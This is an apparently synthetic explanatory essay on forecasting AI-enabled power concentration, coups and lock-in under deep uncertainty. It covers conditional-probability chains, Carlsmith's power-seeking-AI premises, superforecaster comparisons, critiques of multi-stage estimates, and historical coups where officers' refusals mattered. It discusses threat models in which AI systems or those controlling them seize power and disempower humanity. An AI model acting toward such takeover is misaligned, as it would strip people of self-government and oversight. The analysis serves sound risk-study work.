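# Forecasting severe, low-probability political outcomes from technology under deep uncertainty

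## What counts as a severe political outcome, and what deep uncertainty means

Forecasting severe political outcomes from technology means judging whether a new technology will help to end self-government, for how many people and for how long. Artificial intelligence (AI) now gets the most attention. A government drafting rules for AI developers, or a company deciding who may use its most capable model, has to decide how seriously to take the claim that AI could let a handful of people rule without anyone else's cooperation. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks that prospect among the world's most pressing problems but grants that it is far from guaranteed. Officials cannot estimate its likelihood from the many coups and dictatorships of the past, because every past dictator needed soldiers, police and clerks, and nobody has yet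 ruled a country with machines in their place.

A probability for a severe political outcome means little without a definition of that outcome, and political scientists use several related terms that are easy to confuse.

### The political outcomes

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of elections, courts, media and other limits on an elected government. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, uses the term more broadly for any state-led weakening or removal of the institutions that sustain a democracy, at whatever speed. But as IFES's *Defining Key Concepts* points out, calling every deterioration backsliding puts very dissimilar cases under one label. The most important gradual form today is what Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader removes checks one at a time and by legal means. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum gave the president the power to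 name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law then gave the justice minister control over the bodies that appoint and discipline judges, and within six months more than three thousand judges had lost their posts. Elected officials made each of these changes, so a forecaster has no obvious date for the end of democracy.

A coup has a specific date. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define it as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. They call a coup successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. A coup need not involve bloodshed. Mass uprisings and foreign invasions do not count, so Uganda did not have a coup in this sense when Tanzania's army drove out Idi Amin in 1979.

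An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that relies on AI systems for work that once needed many human supporters. Hadshar lists the leaders of AI companies among the possible culprits. Powell and Thyne count an event as a coup only if the plotters come from inside the state, so their data would exclude a government takeover by company leaders from outside it.

In a self-coup, someone who already holds office takes power unlawfully. Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, shut down Congress and took over the courts in April 1992 with the army's backing. South Korea's president Yoon Suk Yeol tried something similar in December 2024, when he declared martial law against an opposition-led legislature, which voted the decree down within hours. A self-coup is faster and more openly illegal than backsliding, though Hadshar calls the line between them blurry and political,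 and leaders have strong reasons to stay on the legal side of it.

Consolidated autocracy is a condition in which rulers face no real competition for office, unlike the earlier terms, which describe ways of gaining power. Freedom House's *Nations in Transit Methodology* (2024) gives countries from Central Europe to Central Asia a score from 1 to 7, the average of seven ratings for matters such as elections, courts and corruption. It classes those scoring 2 or below as consolidated authoritarian regimes. In such countries a change of leader is unlikely without a death or a revolution. Countries can still leave the category. Asia-Plus (2017) reported that Kyrgyzstan had left it after competitive parliamentary elections earlier in the decade, but had since fallen back into it.

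Totalitarian regimes control more of people's lives than authoritarian ones. The political scientist Juan Linz drew the classic distinction in the 1960s, using Franco's Spain as his example of authoritarianism. An authoritarian ruler tolerates some independent groups and mostly leaves people alone if they keep out of politics, while a totalitarian ruler imposes a single ideology, demands active participation and interferes in work, family and belief. Freedom House puts both kinds of regime in its lowest category, which is one reason we can learn little from a count of "autocracies" about how people live in them.

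Extreme power concentration means that a very small group holds largely unchecked power over everyone else. This goes much further than a coup. Hadshar observes that no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions, so a group that seized one state might still be far from holding that much power. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*: AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire power, that actor must use it to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

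The last of those conditions is close to what other writers call lock-in, a political order so secure that it lasts for generations or longer and is very hard to reverse. It is better to define lock-in separately from concentration, because power could concentrate and then scatter again when the ruler died or a rival caught up. A forecaster who puts both into one definition has to estimate two different things with one number.

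### A scale of severity

General definitions of catastrophe do not distinguish well between political outcomes. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it threatens widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and existential if it threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Most coups fall below the lower threshold and a worldwide lock-in might reach the higher one, but many political outcomes fall between the two. It is more useful to classify political outcomes by how deeply the rulers control people's lives, how many people they control, and for how long.

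| Outcome | Depth of control | People affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic backsliding | Checks on the government weaken; the opposition can often still win | One country | Years, often reversible |
| Coup or self-coup | Control of the executive; what follows varies | One country | Seven days is enough for Powell and Thyne to count a coup as a success |
| Consolidated autocracy | No real competition for office | One country | Often until the ruler dies or a revolution succeeds |
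| Totalitarianism | Politics, work, belief and family life | One country, or several under one power | From a few years to generations |
| Extreme power concentration | Largely unchecked power | Most of humankind | Open |
| Lock-in | Any | Any | Generations or longer |

Three regimes show how much the measures can differ. Peru after 1992 ranks low on depth, since opposition parties and newspapers survived, and Fujimori's rule over some 22 million people ended in 2000. Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge is an extreme case of depth. By Hadshar's figure, the regime murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, but it governed only about eight million people, and Vietnam's army overthrew it after less than four years. North Korea combines depth with duration, since three generations of one family have ruled it since 1948, but its roughly 26 million people are only about 0.3 percent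 of the world's population.

No regime in history has reached extremes of depth, reach and duration together. By Hadshar's count, close to six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but they live under many separate governments that compete with one another. The claim about AI is that it could combine these three extremes for the first time.

The scale does not produce a single ranking. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether four years of the Khmer Rouge were worse than seventy-eight years of the Kims, because the answer depends on their values.

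### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, which ordinary speech mixes up. Under risk, a person can work out the odds, either from the structure of the thing (a fair die has six equal faces) or from a long run of similar cases. Knight's example was a champagne maker who loses a steady share of bottles to bursting. The maker cannot tell which bottle will burst but can treat the loss as a fixed cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for decisions such as whether to enlarge a factory, where the situation is too unusual to belong to any large group of similar cases. The owner still forms an estimate, but has no record of frequencies to base it on.

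John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction. In a 1937 article he listed matters that, unlike roulette, were uncertain in his sense: the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, and the place of private owners of wealth in the social system of 1970, which was a political forecast over thirty-three years. He held that there was no scientific basis for calculating a probability for such matters, but that people have to act anyway. Followers of the mathematician Frank Ramsey reply that anyone who acts reveals implicit odds by the bets they would accept, so a probability always exists as a degree of belief. Even if they are right, two well-informed people may hold very different degrees of belief, with no evidence available to settle the disagreement.

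Policy analysts call that situation deep uncertainty. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) define it as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that links causes to effects, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the outcomes. This goes beyond Knight's concept by including disagreement as well as ignorance, and by including uncertainty about how to value the outcomes.

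In arguments about AI and political power, people disagree about all three. They disagree about the model, for instance whether rulers with automated armies would still need their officers' consent. They disagree about the probabilities even when they share a model. They also disagree about values, because some forms of concentrated power might reduce other dangers. Hadshar considers the argument that a sole AI developer would have no competitor to race against, and so less reason to skimp on safety, and that one dominant country would face no great-power war. Hadshar finds this argument inconclusive because the struggle to reach such a position could raise the stakes and push the contenders to take reckless risks.

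The chance of rolling a double six with two fair dice is 1 in 36, and anyone who doubts it can throw the dice a few thousand times. An election next month is harder to forecast, but the forecaster knows the candidates, has polls, knows roughly how far polls have missed in the past, and will learn the result in weeks. Two competent forecasters may disagree about a candidate's chances, giving 60 and 70 percent for example, but seldom as widely as 5 and 95 percent.

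Nobody can list the possible outcomes of world politics in 2060, let alone judge how likely each one is. An analyst in 1992, looking the same distance ahead to 2026, would have had to think of smartphones and chatbots before asking how they might affect governments. Lempert and colleagues recall how the sudden and peaceful end of the Cold War discredited long-range prediction. They also note that people alive in the future will make decisions that shape it, a source of uncertainty that better data cannot remove.

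### Why an asteroid is easier

Rarity alone does not make an event hard to forecast. No large asteroid has struck a city in recorded history, yet astronomers can give a meaningful probability that a particular one will. In February 2025 NASA's estimate that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 rose to about 3 percent, then fell close to zero within days as new observations narrowed the orbit. Astronomers agreed on the laws of motion and could test the forecast against each night's observations.

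Few past political events are relevant, and they differ from the cases being forecast in ways that may matter. For example, a coup by sixty soldiers in a small country in the 1960s is weak evidence about how likely a coup is in a nuclear power with automated forces.

People also react to forecasts, which can change the outcome. An accurate warning that AI could help a president seize power may lead a legislature to write safeguards, and then look like a false alarm because no seizure happened. Hadshar worries that publicity could instead make a power grab more likely, by giving ambitious people ideas or starting a scramble in which each side grabs power for fear that another will. Political motives have also shaped the historical record. Governments have invented coup plots to justify repression, which is one reason Powell and Thyne don't count plots and rumours.

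Definitions also complicate the counting of coups. When Powell and Thyne compared fourteen earlier lists, they found that roughly 800 of 1,259 alleged events failed to meet their own definition, often because someone had counted a rumour, an insurgency or a protest. They removed 52 cases because the leader was seizing extra power from within office. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, studied such self-coups separately and found 147 between 1950 and 2022, plus 90 candidates that did not fully meet his criteria. An article in Asia Times by scholars assembling another dataset gives 46 since 1945, but only for democratically elected leaders. These totals are compatible because they measure different things, but a forecaster's choice among them can change the result several-fold.

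The last difficulty is slow feedback, which gets worse as the outcome gets more severe. Powell and Thyne entered a coup attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 in their running list and promised to code the result within a week. A forecast that a regime will last for generations can be proved wrong early if the regime falls, but it cannot be confirmed in the forecaster's lifetime.

### Conditional probability and expected loss

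Two pieces of arithmetic recur in every serious estimate of such outcomes. A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. In symbols, the probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

In a made-up example of 1,000 countries, 200 governments hand most of their army to autonomous systems, and 20 of those 200 countries then suffer a successful coup. Of the other 800 countries, 8 do. The probability of a coup given an automated army is 20 out of 200, or 10 percent, while the probability of a coup in a country picked at random is 28 out of 1,000, or 2.8 percent. Someone who hears "10 percent if armies are automated" but remembers only "10 percent" will overestimate the risk for a random country more than threefold. Reversing the condition also changes the probability. If a country suffered a coup, the probability that it had an automated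 army is 20 out of 28, or about 71 percent. An argument that goes from capable AI to lasting authoritarian control through six premises is a series of such conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier premises are true.

Expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. If a failure of oversight would cost a country $2 billion and has a 1 percent chance of happening, the expected loss is $20 million. A safeguard that halves the chance is then worth $10 million, and the country should buy it at a price of $5 million. If the true chance is 0.1 percent, the same safeguard is worth only $1 million and the country should not buy it. The break-even chance is 0.5 percent. Parties who disagree widely about the probability can still agree to buy the safeguard if all their estimates are above 0.5 percent. This is part of the appeal of robust decision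 making, which looks for policies that do acceptably well across many possible futures.

The method is harder to apply to severe political outcomes. If the loss in the example were a thousand times larger, at $2 trillion, the turning point would drop to 0.0005 percent, or 1 in 200,000, which no forecaster of politics can distinguish from zero. For lock-in, people don't even agree on the size of the loss, since it depends on how many future generations one counts and on what life under the regime would be like.

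## How a chain of claims becomes a probability

People who warn that AI could lead to lasting authoritarian rule usually describe several developments that happen in order. Writing the argument out as separate claims lets a reader accept some and doubt others. It has six premises:

1. AI can do the work of the soldiers, officials and analysts on whom rulers depend.
2. A few people control that AI.
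3. Someone uses it to take or extend power unlawfully, and the checks that should prevent this fail.
4. The resulting rule suppresses opposition at home.
5. Other states cannot contain it, or it spreads.
6. It lasts for generations.

The probabilities are conditional, so the one for premise 3 is the chance of a successful power grab if capable AI exists and a few people control it.

The chain can stop at any premise, and the outcome may still be bad if the chain stops halfway. Suppose, for illustration, that the six premises have probabilities of 70, 50, 10, 60, 20 and 30 percent.

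| Last premise to come true | Resulting situation | Chance of getting at least this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI could replace much of a state's workforce, but many people share control of it | 70% |
| 2 | A few people could misuse it, but nobody tries or the checks hold | 35% |
| 3 | A coup or self-coup succeeds, but opponents survive and may win power back | 3.5% |
| 4 | Consolidated autocracy or totalitarianism in one country | 2.1% |
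| 5 | A regime that other states cannot contain, but that falls within a few decades | 0.42% |
| 6 | Lock-in | 0.13% |

With these numbers, the chance of lock-in is about 1 in 800, while the chance of any successful power grab is about 1 in 29. Nearly nine in ten of those power grabs stay within one country. A forecaster who publishes only the lock-in figure leaves out the outcomes that a government is most likely to face.

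A bad outcome can happen without all six premises being true. The Kims have ruled North Korea for three generations without spreading their system abroad, so premise 6 can come true without premise 5. Premise 3 requires an unlawful act, but a leader who removes checks one at a time by legal means, as happened in Turkey, could end up with the same powers as a plotter. Multiplying the six numbers gives the probability of one path, so the total risk of lasting authoritarian control is at least that high.

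### Multiplying steps and combining routes

The rule for a chain of steps is

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5).

The probability that every claim in a chain is true is exactly the probability of the first claim multiplied by the probability of each later claim, given that all the earlier ones are true. This holds whether or not the claims influence one another. The product shrinks quickly as the chain gets longer. Six claims at 90 percent each give 53 percent, and six at 50 percent each give 1.6 percent.

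Alternative routes to the same outcome need a different rule. Someone might take power through a military coup, a self-coup, a company's hidden control of government AI systems, a rigged election or a foreign attack. If each route has a 3 percent chance of success and they are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.97 to the fifth power, or about 86 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 14 percent.

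If an outcome could come about by five routes, each with a 3 percent chance, its total probability depends on how much the routes overlap. If no two of them can happen together, the chances add up to 15 percent. If all five would succeed in the same circumstances and fail in all others, the total is only 3 percent, and listing more routes of that kind would not raise it.

A realistic model usually needs both rules, multiplying the probabilities of the steps within each route and then combining the routes. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue against using one product for every kind of AI catastrophe, because a system that escapes control and a system that obeys a malicious owner do harm through different steps. They also insist that each link needs its own evidence. In the political case, proof that AI can replace tax inspectors would support part of premise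 1 but would not show whether a court or an army would resist a coup.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known model of this type concerns a different danger, in which AI systems themselves seize power from humans. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that this would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It considers systems that can make plans, understand what they would gain from power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. Multiplying its six conditional probabilities gives about 5 percent.

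Carlsmith was quite optimistic about some steps. He assigned only a 40 percent probability to the premise that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive, partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release. But if that premise held, he thought less responsible developers would use risky systems anyway and others would follow to avoid falling behind. His overall estimate excludes cases in which the wrong people gain too much power through AI, so it cannot serve as an estimate of AI-enabled dictatorship.

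He also warned readers not to rely on the number. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, but the updated paper gives no new figures for the individual premises.

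The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Carlsmith published their answers, last updated in May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

| Premise, given the ones before it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
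| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
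| All six | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's total and the superforecasters' total differ by a factor of five, but the gap on the last three premises is about fiftyfold. Those premises multiply to 25 percent for Carlsmith and 0.5 percent for the superforecasters. The superforecasters were more worried about the first three premises, which multiply to 42 percent for them and 21 percent for Carlsmith. Nearly all of the dispute is about whether people could stop a dangerous system after it had begun to do serious damage, and whether losing power to it would be a catastrophe. Carlsmith regards the second question as largely ethical, and he saw less reason to defer to good forecasters on it.

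The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2 percent, well below the 1 percent they gave for the whole argument. One possible reason is that the product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three people judge a two-step argument. One gives the steps 90 and 10 percent, another 10 and 90, and the third 10 and 10. The median for each step is 10 percent, so multiplying the medians gives 1 percent. But the three people's own totals are 9, 9 and 1 percent, with a median of 9 percent. Multiplying a panel's median answers can therefore give a number that hardly anyone on the panel believes.

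Carlsmith did not move his estimate far towards the superforecasters' estimates, because he found few of their written arguments persuasive and was unsure how much to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He became somewhat more sceptical of his own view, however, since he would have grown more confident if they had agreed with him.

### The charge that long chains mislead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks people should not use this method at all. His main example, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of whether Donald Trump would win the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, and so about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six, and prediction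 markets put his chance of the nomination at 75 percent. At 50 percent for each of the two remaining stages, it would have been only 25 percent.

Silver's low initial forecast may have been reasonable, as Yudkowsky's side concedes, since Trump's success surprised many people. The mistake was to keep using 50 percent for the late stages. A candidate who has won the early primaries is probably much stronger than he first looked, and a forecaster should account for that when estimating the later stages.

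Yudkowsky finds two other faults in arguments like this. Forecasters often treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into more stages. If forecasters assign 80 percent to each of ten stages that should get 98 percent, the combined probability is 11 percent instead of 82 percent.

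*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) answers Yudkowsky's attack on Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman pointed out that he had used conditional probabilities and could see only one plausible route to revival. He agreed that it is hard to imagine a surprising run of successes and update as much as one would after seeing it. But he thought estimating each step was still better than making a single guess about a large and uncertain matter. He noted that businesses use this method to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something, and do much better than if they guess the total directly. That defence is weaker for political forecasts, because nobody can check the steps to an AI-enabled coup against thousands of cases, as a shop can with its customers.

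Nate Soares, another researcher who considers AI extremely dangerous, objected to Carlsmith's estimate. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he called 5 percent "much too low". His own version multiplies three premises, at 85, 95 and 95 percent, to get about 77 percent. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the basic disagreement. Carlsmith treats catastrophe as something that requires six conditions to hold together, while Soares thinks any one of several conditions could cause it. If Soares is right, survival requires a long run of successes, and sceptics who multiply the probabilities of many steps to catastrophe should instead multiply those of the steps to survival.

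Carlsmith had anticipated part of this criticism. He accepted that his overall estimate was a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises, and he thought scenarios outside them might add a percentage point or two. He also tried the argument with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six.

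*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in an essay contest, reports a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. They estimated the probability of each step to catastrophe and, separately, of catastrophe itself. Their average answers for the steps multiplied to 18.7 percent, while their average direct estimate was 23.2 percent. Among the 14 who called themselves experts, the figures were 29.6 and 39.1 percent. The product was lower in both cases, as Yudkowsky would expect, but only by a fifth to a quarter. However, the same people gave both sets of answers and may have adjusted one to fit the other.

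The product rule still holds, but people often put poor numbers into it, and the argument as a whole may be wrong even after they check those numbers. A forecaster who gives premise 4 a low probability should be able to describe a world in which premises 1 to 3 have come true and explain why opposition would survive there.

### Why detailed stories can seem too likely

Other errors push estimates up. The best known is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. This can't be true, because whenever both events happen, each one happens. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* gives an example from the Biden presidency: Joe Biden being removed from office and Kamala Harris then becoming president could not be more likely than Harris becoming the next president in any way.

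Professional forecasters, too, can judge a detailed scenario more likely than a single event within it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The typical answers were 0.14 percent for the first and 0.47 percent for the second. The second scenario was less likely because it also required an invasion, but the invasion gave a reason for the suspension and made the scenario seem more than three times as likely. Naming the general, the drone fleet and the date in an account of an AI-enabled coup has the same effect.

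People also tend not to multiply probabilities when they should. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) connects this habit with Yudkowsky's criticism. Someone with a 90 percent chance of opening each of ten independent locks has only a 35 percent chance of opening them all. Expecting better odds is more reasonable if opening the first few locks shows that the person is good at picking locks, because the chances of opening the later ones are then higher.

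Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) studied how estimates change when a question lists the ways an event could occur, which they call unpacking. In one experiment, students attributed 58 percent of deaths in the United States to natural causes. Other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73 percent. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32 to 53 percent when the question listed accidents and homicide separately. Both versions covered the same deaths, but people think of a cause more easily when the question names it.

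A forecaster who lists a dozen ways for AI to produce a dictator may get a higher total probability than one who considers the outcome as a whole. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes this criticism of arguments built on many alternative routes. If ten independent routes each have a true chance of 1 percent, the total is just under 10 percent. If the forecaster gives each one 5 percent, which still sounds cautious, the total is 40 percent.

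But leaving out routes to an outcome also causes errors. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree, a branching diagram of the possible reasons a car would not start. The full diagram had branches for the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and other specific causes, plus one for "all other problems". People who saw it assigned an average of 7.8 percent of failures to "all other problems". Others saw a diagram without the branches for the starting system, ignition and vandalism. To account for the missing causes, they should have assigned 46.8 percent to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14 percent. Experienced mechanics made much the same error.

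Both experiments suggest that a list of routes to authoritarian control needs a branch for routes nobody has thought of. The forecaster should ask several people to draw up lists separately before deciding how much probability to give that branch, and should then compare the total for the completed list with an estimate that someone made without seeing it.

### When one fact decides several steps

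The largest errors in either direction can come from steps that share a cause. For example, each step in a chain of six might have a probability of either 90 percent or 10 percent, with an equal chance of each, so the average for every step is 50 percent.

If the six probabilities vary independently and each averages 50 percent, the expected product is 0.5 to the sixth power, or about 1.6 percent. If instead one unknown fact determines them all, so that all six are equally likely to be at 90 percent or at 10 percent, the product is 53 percent in the first case and one in a million in the second. The average of the two is about 27 percent, which is 17 times as high as the independent result, although each step still averages 50 percent.

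A careful forecaster can still use the product rule here. The first step has a 50 percent chance. If it happens, the forecaster should suspect that the unknown fact has the dangerous value, and the chance of the second step rises to 82 percent. If both happen, the third has an 89 percent chance, and the chance of each later step, given the ones before it, is close to 90 percent. Multiplying 50, 82, 89, 90, 90 and 90 percent gives 27 percent. A forecaster who uses 50 percent for every step makes the mistake Yudkowsky accused Silver of making.

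In the political argument, the shared fact might be whether AI systems will reliably carry out illegal orders. If they will, they can replace reluctant soldiers, help a plotter get past the checks and then police the population, so premises 1, 3 and 4 all become more likely. Another might be the size of the gap between the leading AI developer and its rivals. A large gap would help a few people control the technology and make their government harder for other states to contain, so premises 2 and 5 would both become more likely.

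Shared causes can also lower an estimate. Rich democracies may be the most likely to build the necessary AI and also have the strongest courts and legislatures. Premise 1 would then come true mostly where premise 3 is unlikely. A forecaster who averaged each premise's probability over all countries and then multiplied the averages would overestimate the risk.

### Mean and median risk

Bates used the survey of 42 people to argue that AI is probably less dangerous than their average estimates suggest. The method comes from a 2018 paper on extraterrestrial life by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second, and so on, then multiplies the answers together. Bates repeated this 5,000 times and treated each result as a possible world with its own level of risk.

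In about 51 percent of these simulated worlds, the risk of catastrophe was below 3 percent, although multiplying the average answers gives 18.7 percent. One low probability is enough to make the product small, and the other steps can't raise it again because none can exceed 100 percent. A small group of very dangerous worlds kept the mean high, with about 5 percent of the simulations showing a risk of 50 percent or more.

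Bates's headline figure of 1.6 percent is the geometric mean, which gives much more weight to low values than the ordinary mean does. For two worlds with risks of 0.1 and 40 percent, the ordinary mean is about 20 percent and the geometric mean is 2 percent. The median of the simulations was just under 3 percent.

The independent six-step chain is a simpler example of the same pattern. Its mean is 1.6 percent, but its median is 0.07 percent, which is the product when three steps are at 90 percent and three are at 10 percent. More than half of the mean comes from the one combination out of 64 in which all six steps are at 90 percent.

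The mean is the right figure for most decisions. If a catastrophe would cost $2 billion, the expected loss in that example is about $31 million. A government that used the median would put it at $1.5 million and reject a safeguard well worth buying. A person who does not know which possible world is real should also bet according to the mean, because the overall chance of an event is the average of its chances across the possible worlds. Bates's result alone therefore does not make catastrophe less probable than the mean.

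The chain of claims is more useful as a guide to research. Bates argues that funders should try to find out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world, and that the most informative step to investigate is whether people could contain a misbehaving AI system. The experts in the survey gave a 76 percent chance that such a system would disempower humanity, compared with 57 percent for all respondents, and this gap accounted for most of the difference between their overall risk estimates.

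Bates acknowledges that the method breaks down when the steps are correlated. The simulation mixes answers from different people, so it can combine one respondent's fear that AI will be hard to control with another's confidence that people could easily contain it. If pessimists tend to be pessimistic about every step, the simulation contains many worlds that few respondents believe in. The 42 respondents were also volunteers from online communities that already took a strong interest in the subject, and the spread of their opinions may be a poor guide to the real range of possibilities.

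### Attempts, successes and severity

Some forecasters need an estimate of harm over time and not just the probability of a single event. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts below the level of a great-power war could lead to catastrophe as AI improves. For terrorism they use the formula

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity.

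One attempt every ten years, with a 20 percent success rate and 1,000 deaths per success, would mean an expected 20 deaths a year.

Separating the three factors lets forecasters match each piece of evidence to the factor it informs. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023, which shows how quickly armed groups can adopt a new weapon. Kempkey and colleagues judge that skills brought from war zones are likely to make catastrophic attacks succeed more often but unlikely to increase the number of attempts. They expect AI-assisted planning to increase both attempts and successes. They are less sure that it would make attacks more severe, since a good plan does not remove the physical difficulty of carrying out an attack.

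To estimate the risk of war between great powers, Kempkey and colleagues multiply the rate of smaller conflicts by the chance that great powers join opposite sides, the chance that the fighting then escalates, and the chance that attempts to calm it fail. No proxy war led to a great-power war during the Cold War, which they attribute to leaders who managed a continuous danger, sometimes only barely. If AI leaves leaders less time to decide, the Cold War record may understate the chance that attempts to calm a conflict fail.

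A forecaster can divide premise 3 in the same way, into the number of coup attempts and the share that succeed. A plotter who needs fewer accomplices may be more willing to attempt a coup, while a government with better surveillance may stop more attempts. If attempts doubled and the success rate halved, the number of successful coups would stay the same. Severity depends on premises 4 to 6, and a forecaster can estimate it separately for a ruler who lasts a week and one who founds a dynasty.

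Kempkey and colleagues assign no numbers to most of these factors. They do not attempt a formula for the danger that people lose control of AI, because they think the evidence would support only false precision. They also warn that adding their pathways together might count the spread of AI more than once, since it appears in several of them. When they call an increase "likely", they mean that the factor will probably go up by an unspecified amount. A rise in the success rate from 1 percent to either 1.1 or 10 percent would fit that description.

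## Whether AI lets a few people rule without wide cooperation

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers and police supply force, officials collect taxes and run the state, and workers produce the income that pays for both. When enough of them refuse, a ruler can be unable to govern even if troops hold the capital. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, as chancellor. He gave up within five days, after officials ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike cut off the city's power and transport.

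A ruler can get around a refusal by finding someone else who will obey. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order, though the refusals badly damaged Nixon.

If premises 1 and 2 are both true, a ruler with capable AI could always replace people who refuse to cooperate. How much difference this would make depends on how much such refusals contributed to the failure of past power grabs.

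### Moscow in August 1991

On 19 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials declared a state of emergency and sent about 4,000 soldiers and 350 tanks into Moscow. They had already confined the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to his holiday house in Crimea. The group included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, so it formally commanded nearly every armed man in the country. But it still needed someone to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, who was leading the resistance from the republic's parliament building.

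Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, later said that he received an order to arrest Yeltsin that evening and that he and all his deputies refused. He told The Moscow Times (2011) that he then telephoned the commander of Alpha, the KGB's special forces unit, and that the commander agreed to refuse too. According to a recollection published by the Carnegie Endowment (2011), Alpha disobeyed an order to fire on the people outside the building. The coup collapsed on 21 August.

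Officers had good reason to remember events this way. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), a paper from the US National Defense University, notes that many commanders distanced themselves from the plot only after it had failed. Grachev testified that he joined planning sessions on 5 and 16 August. Desk Russie's *Thirty Years Since the August Coup* (2021) says he promised loyalty to both sides throughout. He seems to have been waiting to see who would win, and his refusal probably depended on the plotters looking weak.

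The coup plotters looked very weak. Desk Russie reports that the new head of state, Gennady Yanaev, spent the coup getting drunk, and that a doctor found the prime minister drunk and close to hysteria. The plotters had also failed to arrest Yeltsin at the start, when he was at home with few defenders, which gave the public time to act. Gennady Burbulis, one of Yeltsin's closest aides, told The Moscow Times (2016) that civilian resistance was the second crucial factor in reversing the coup. People brought the tank crews food and put flowers in their gun barrels, and three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles on the last night.

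The refusals took away the August 1991 Soviet coup plotters' last chance to win by force, but the plotters' own mistakes had already made refusing much safer. A more decisive group might have won with the same officers. Obedient machines would have solved the problem with Grachev and the Alpha unit, and no crowd could have won them over with food and flowers, but they would not have fixed the plotters' own failings, such as Yanaev's drinking.

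### Seoul in December 2024

President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the 300-member National Assembly demands it, so lawmakers could end it if enough of them managed to meet. Police closed the Assembly's gates, and soldiers landed by helicopter and broke windows to get in. Staff blocked the corridors with furniture while lawmakers climbed the fence. At about 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, 39 more than the majority required.

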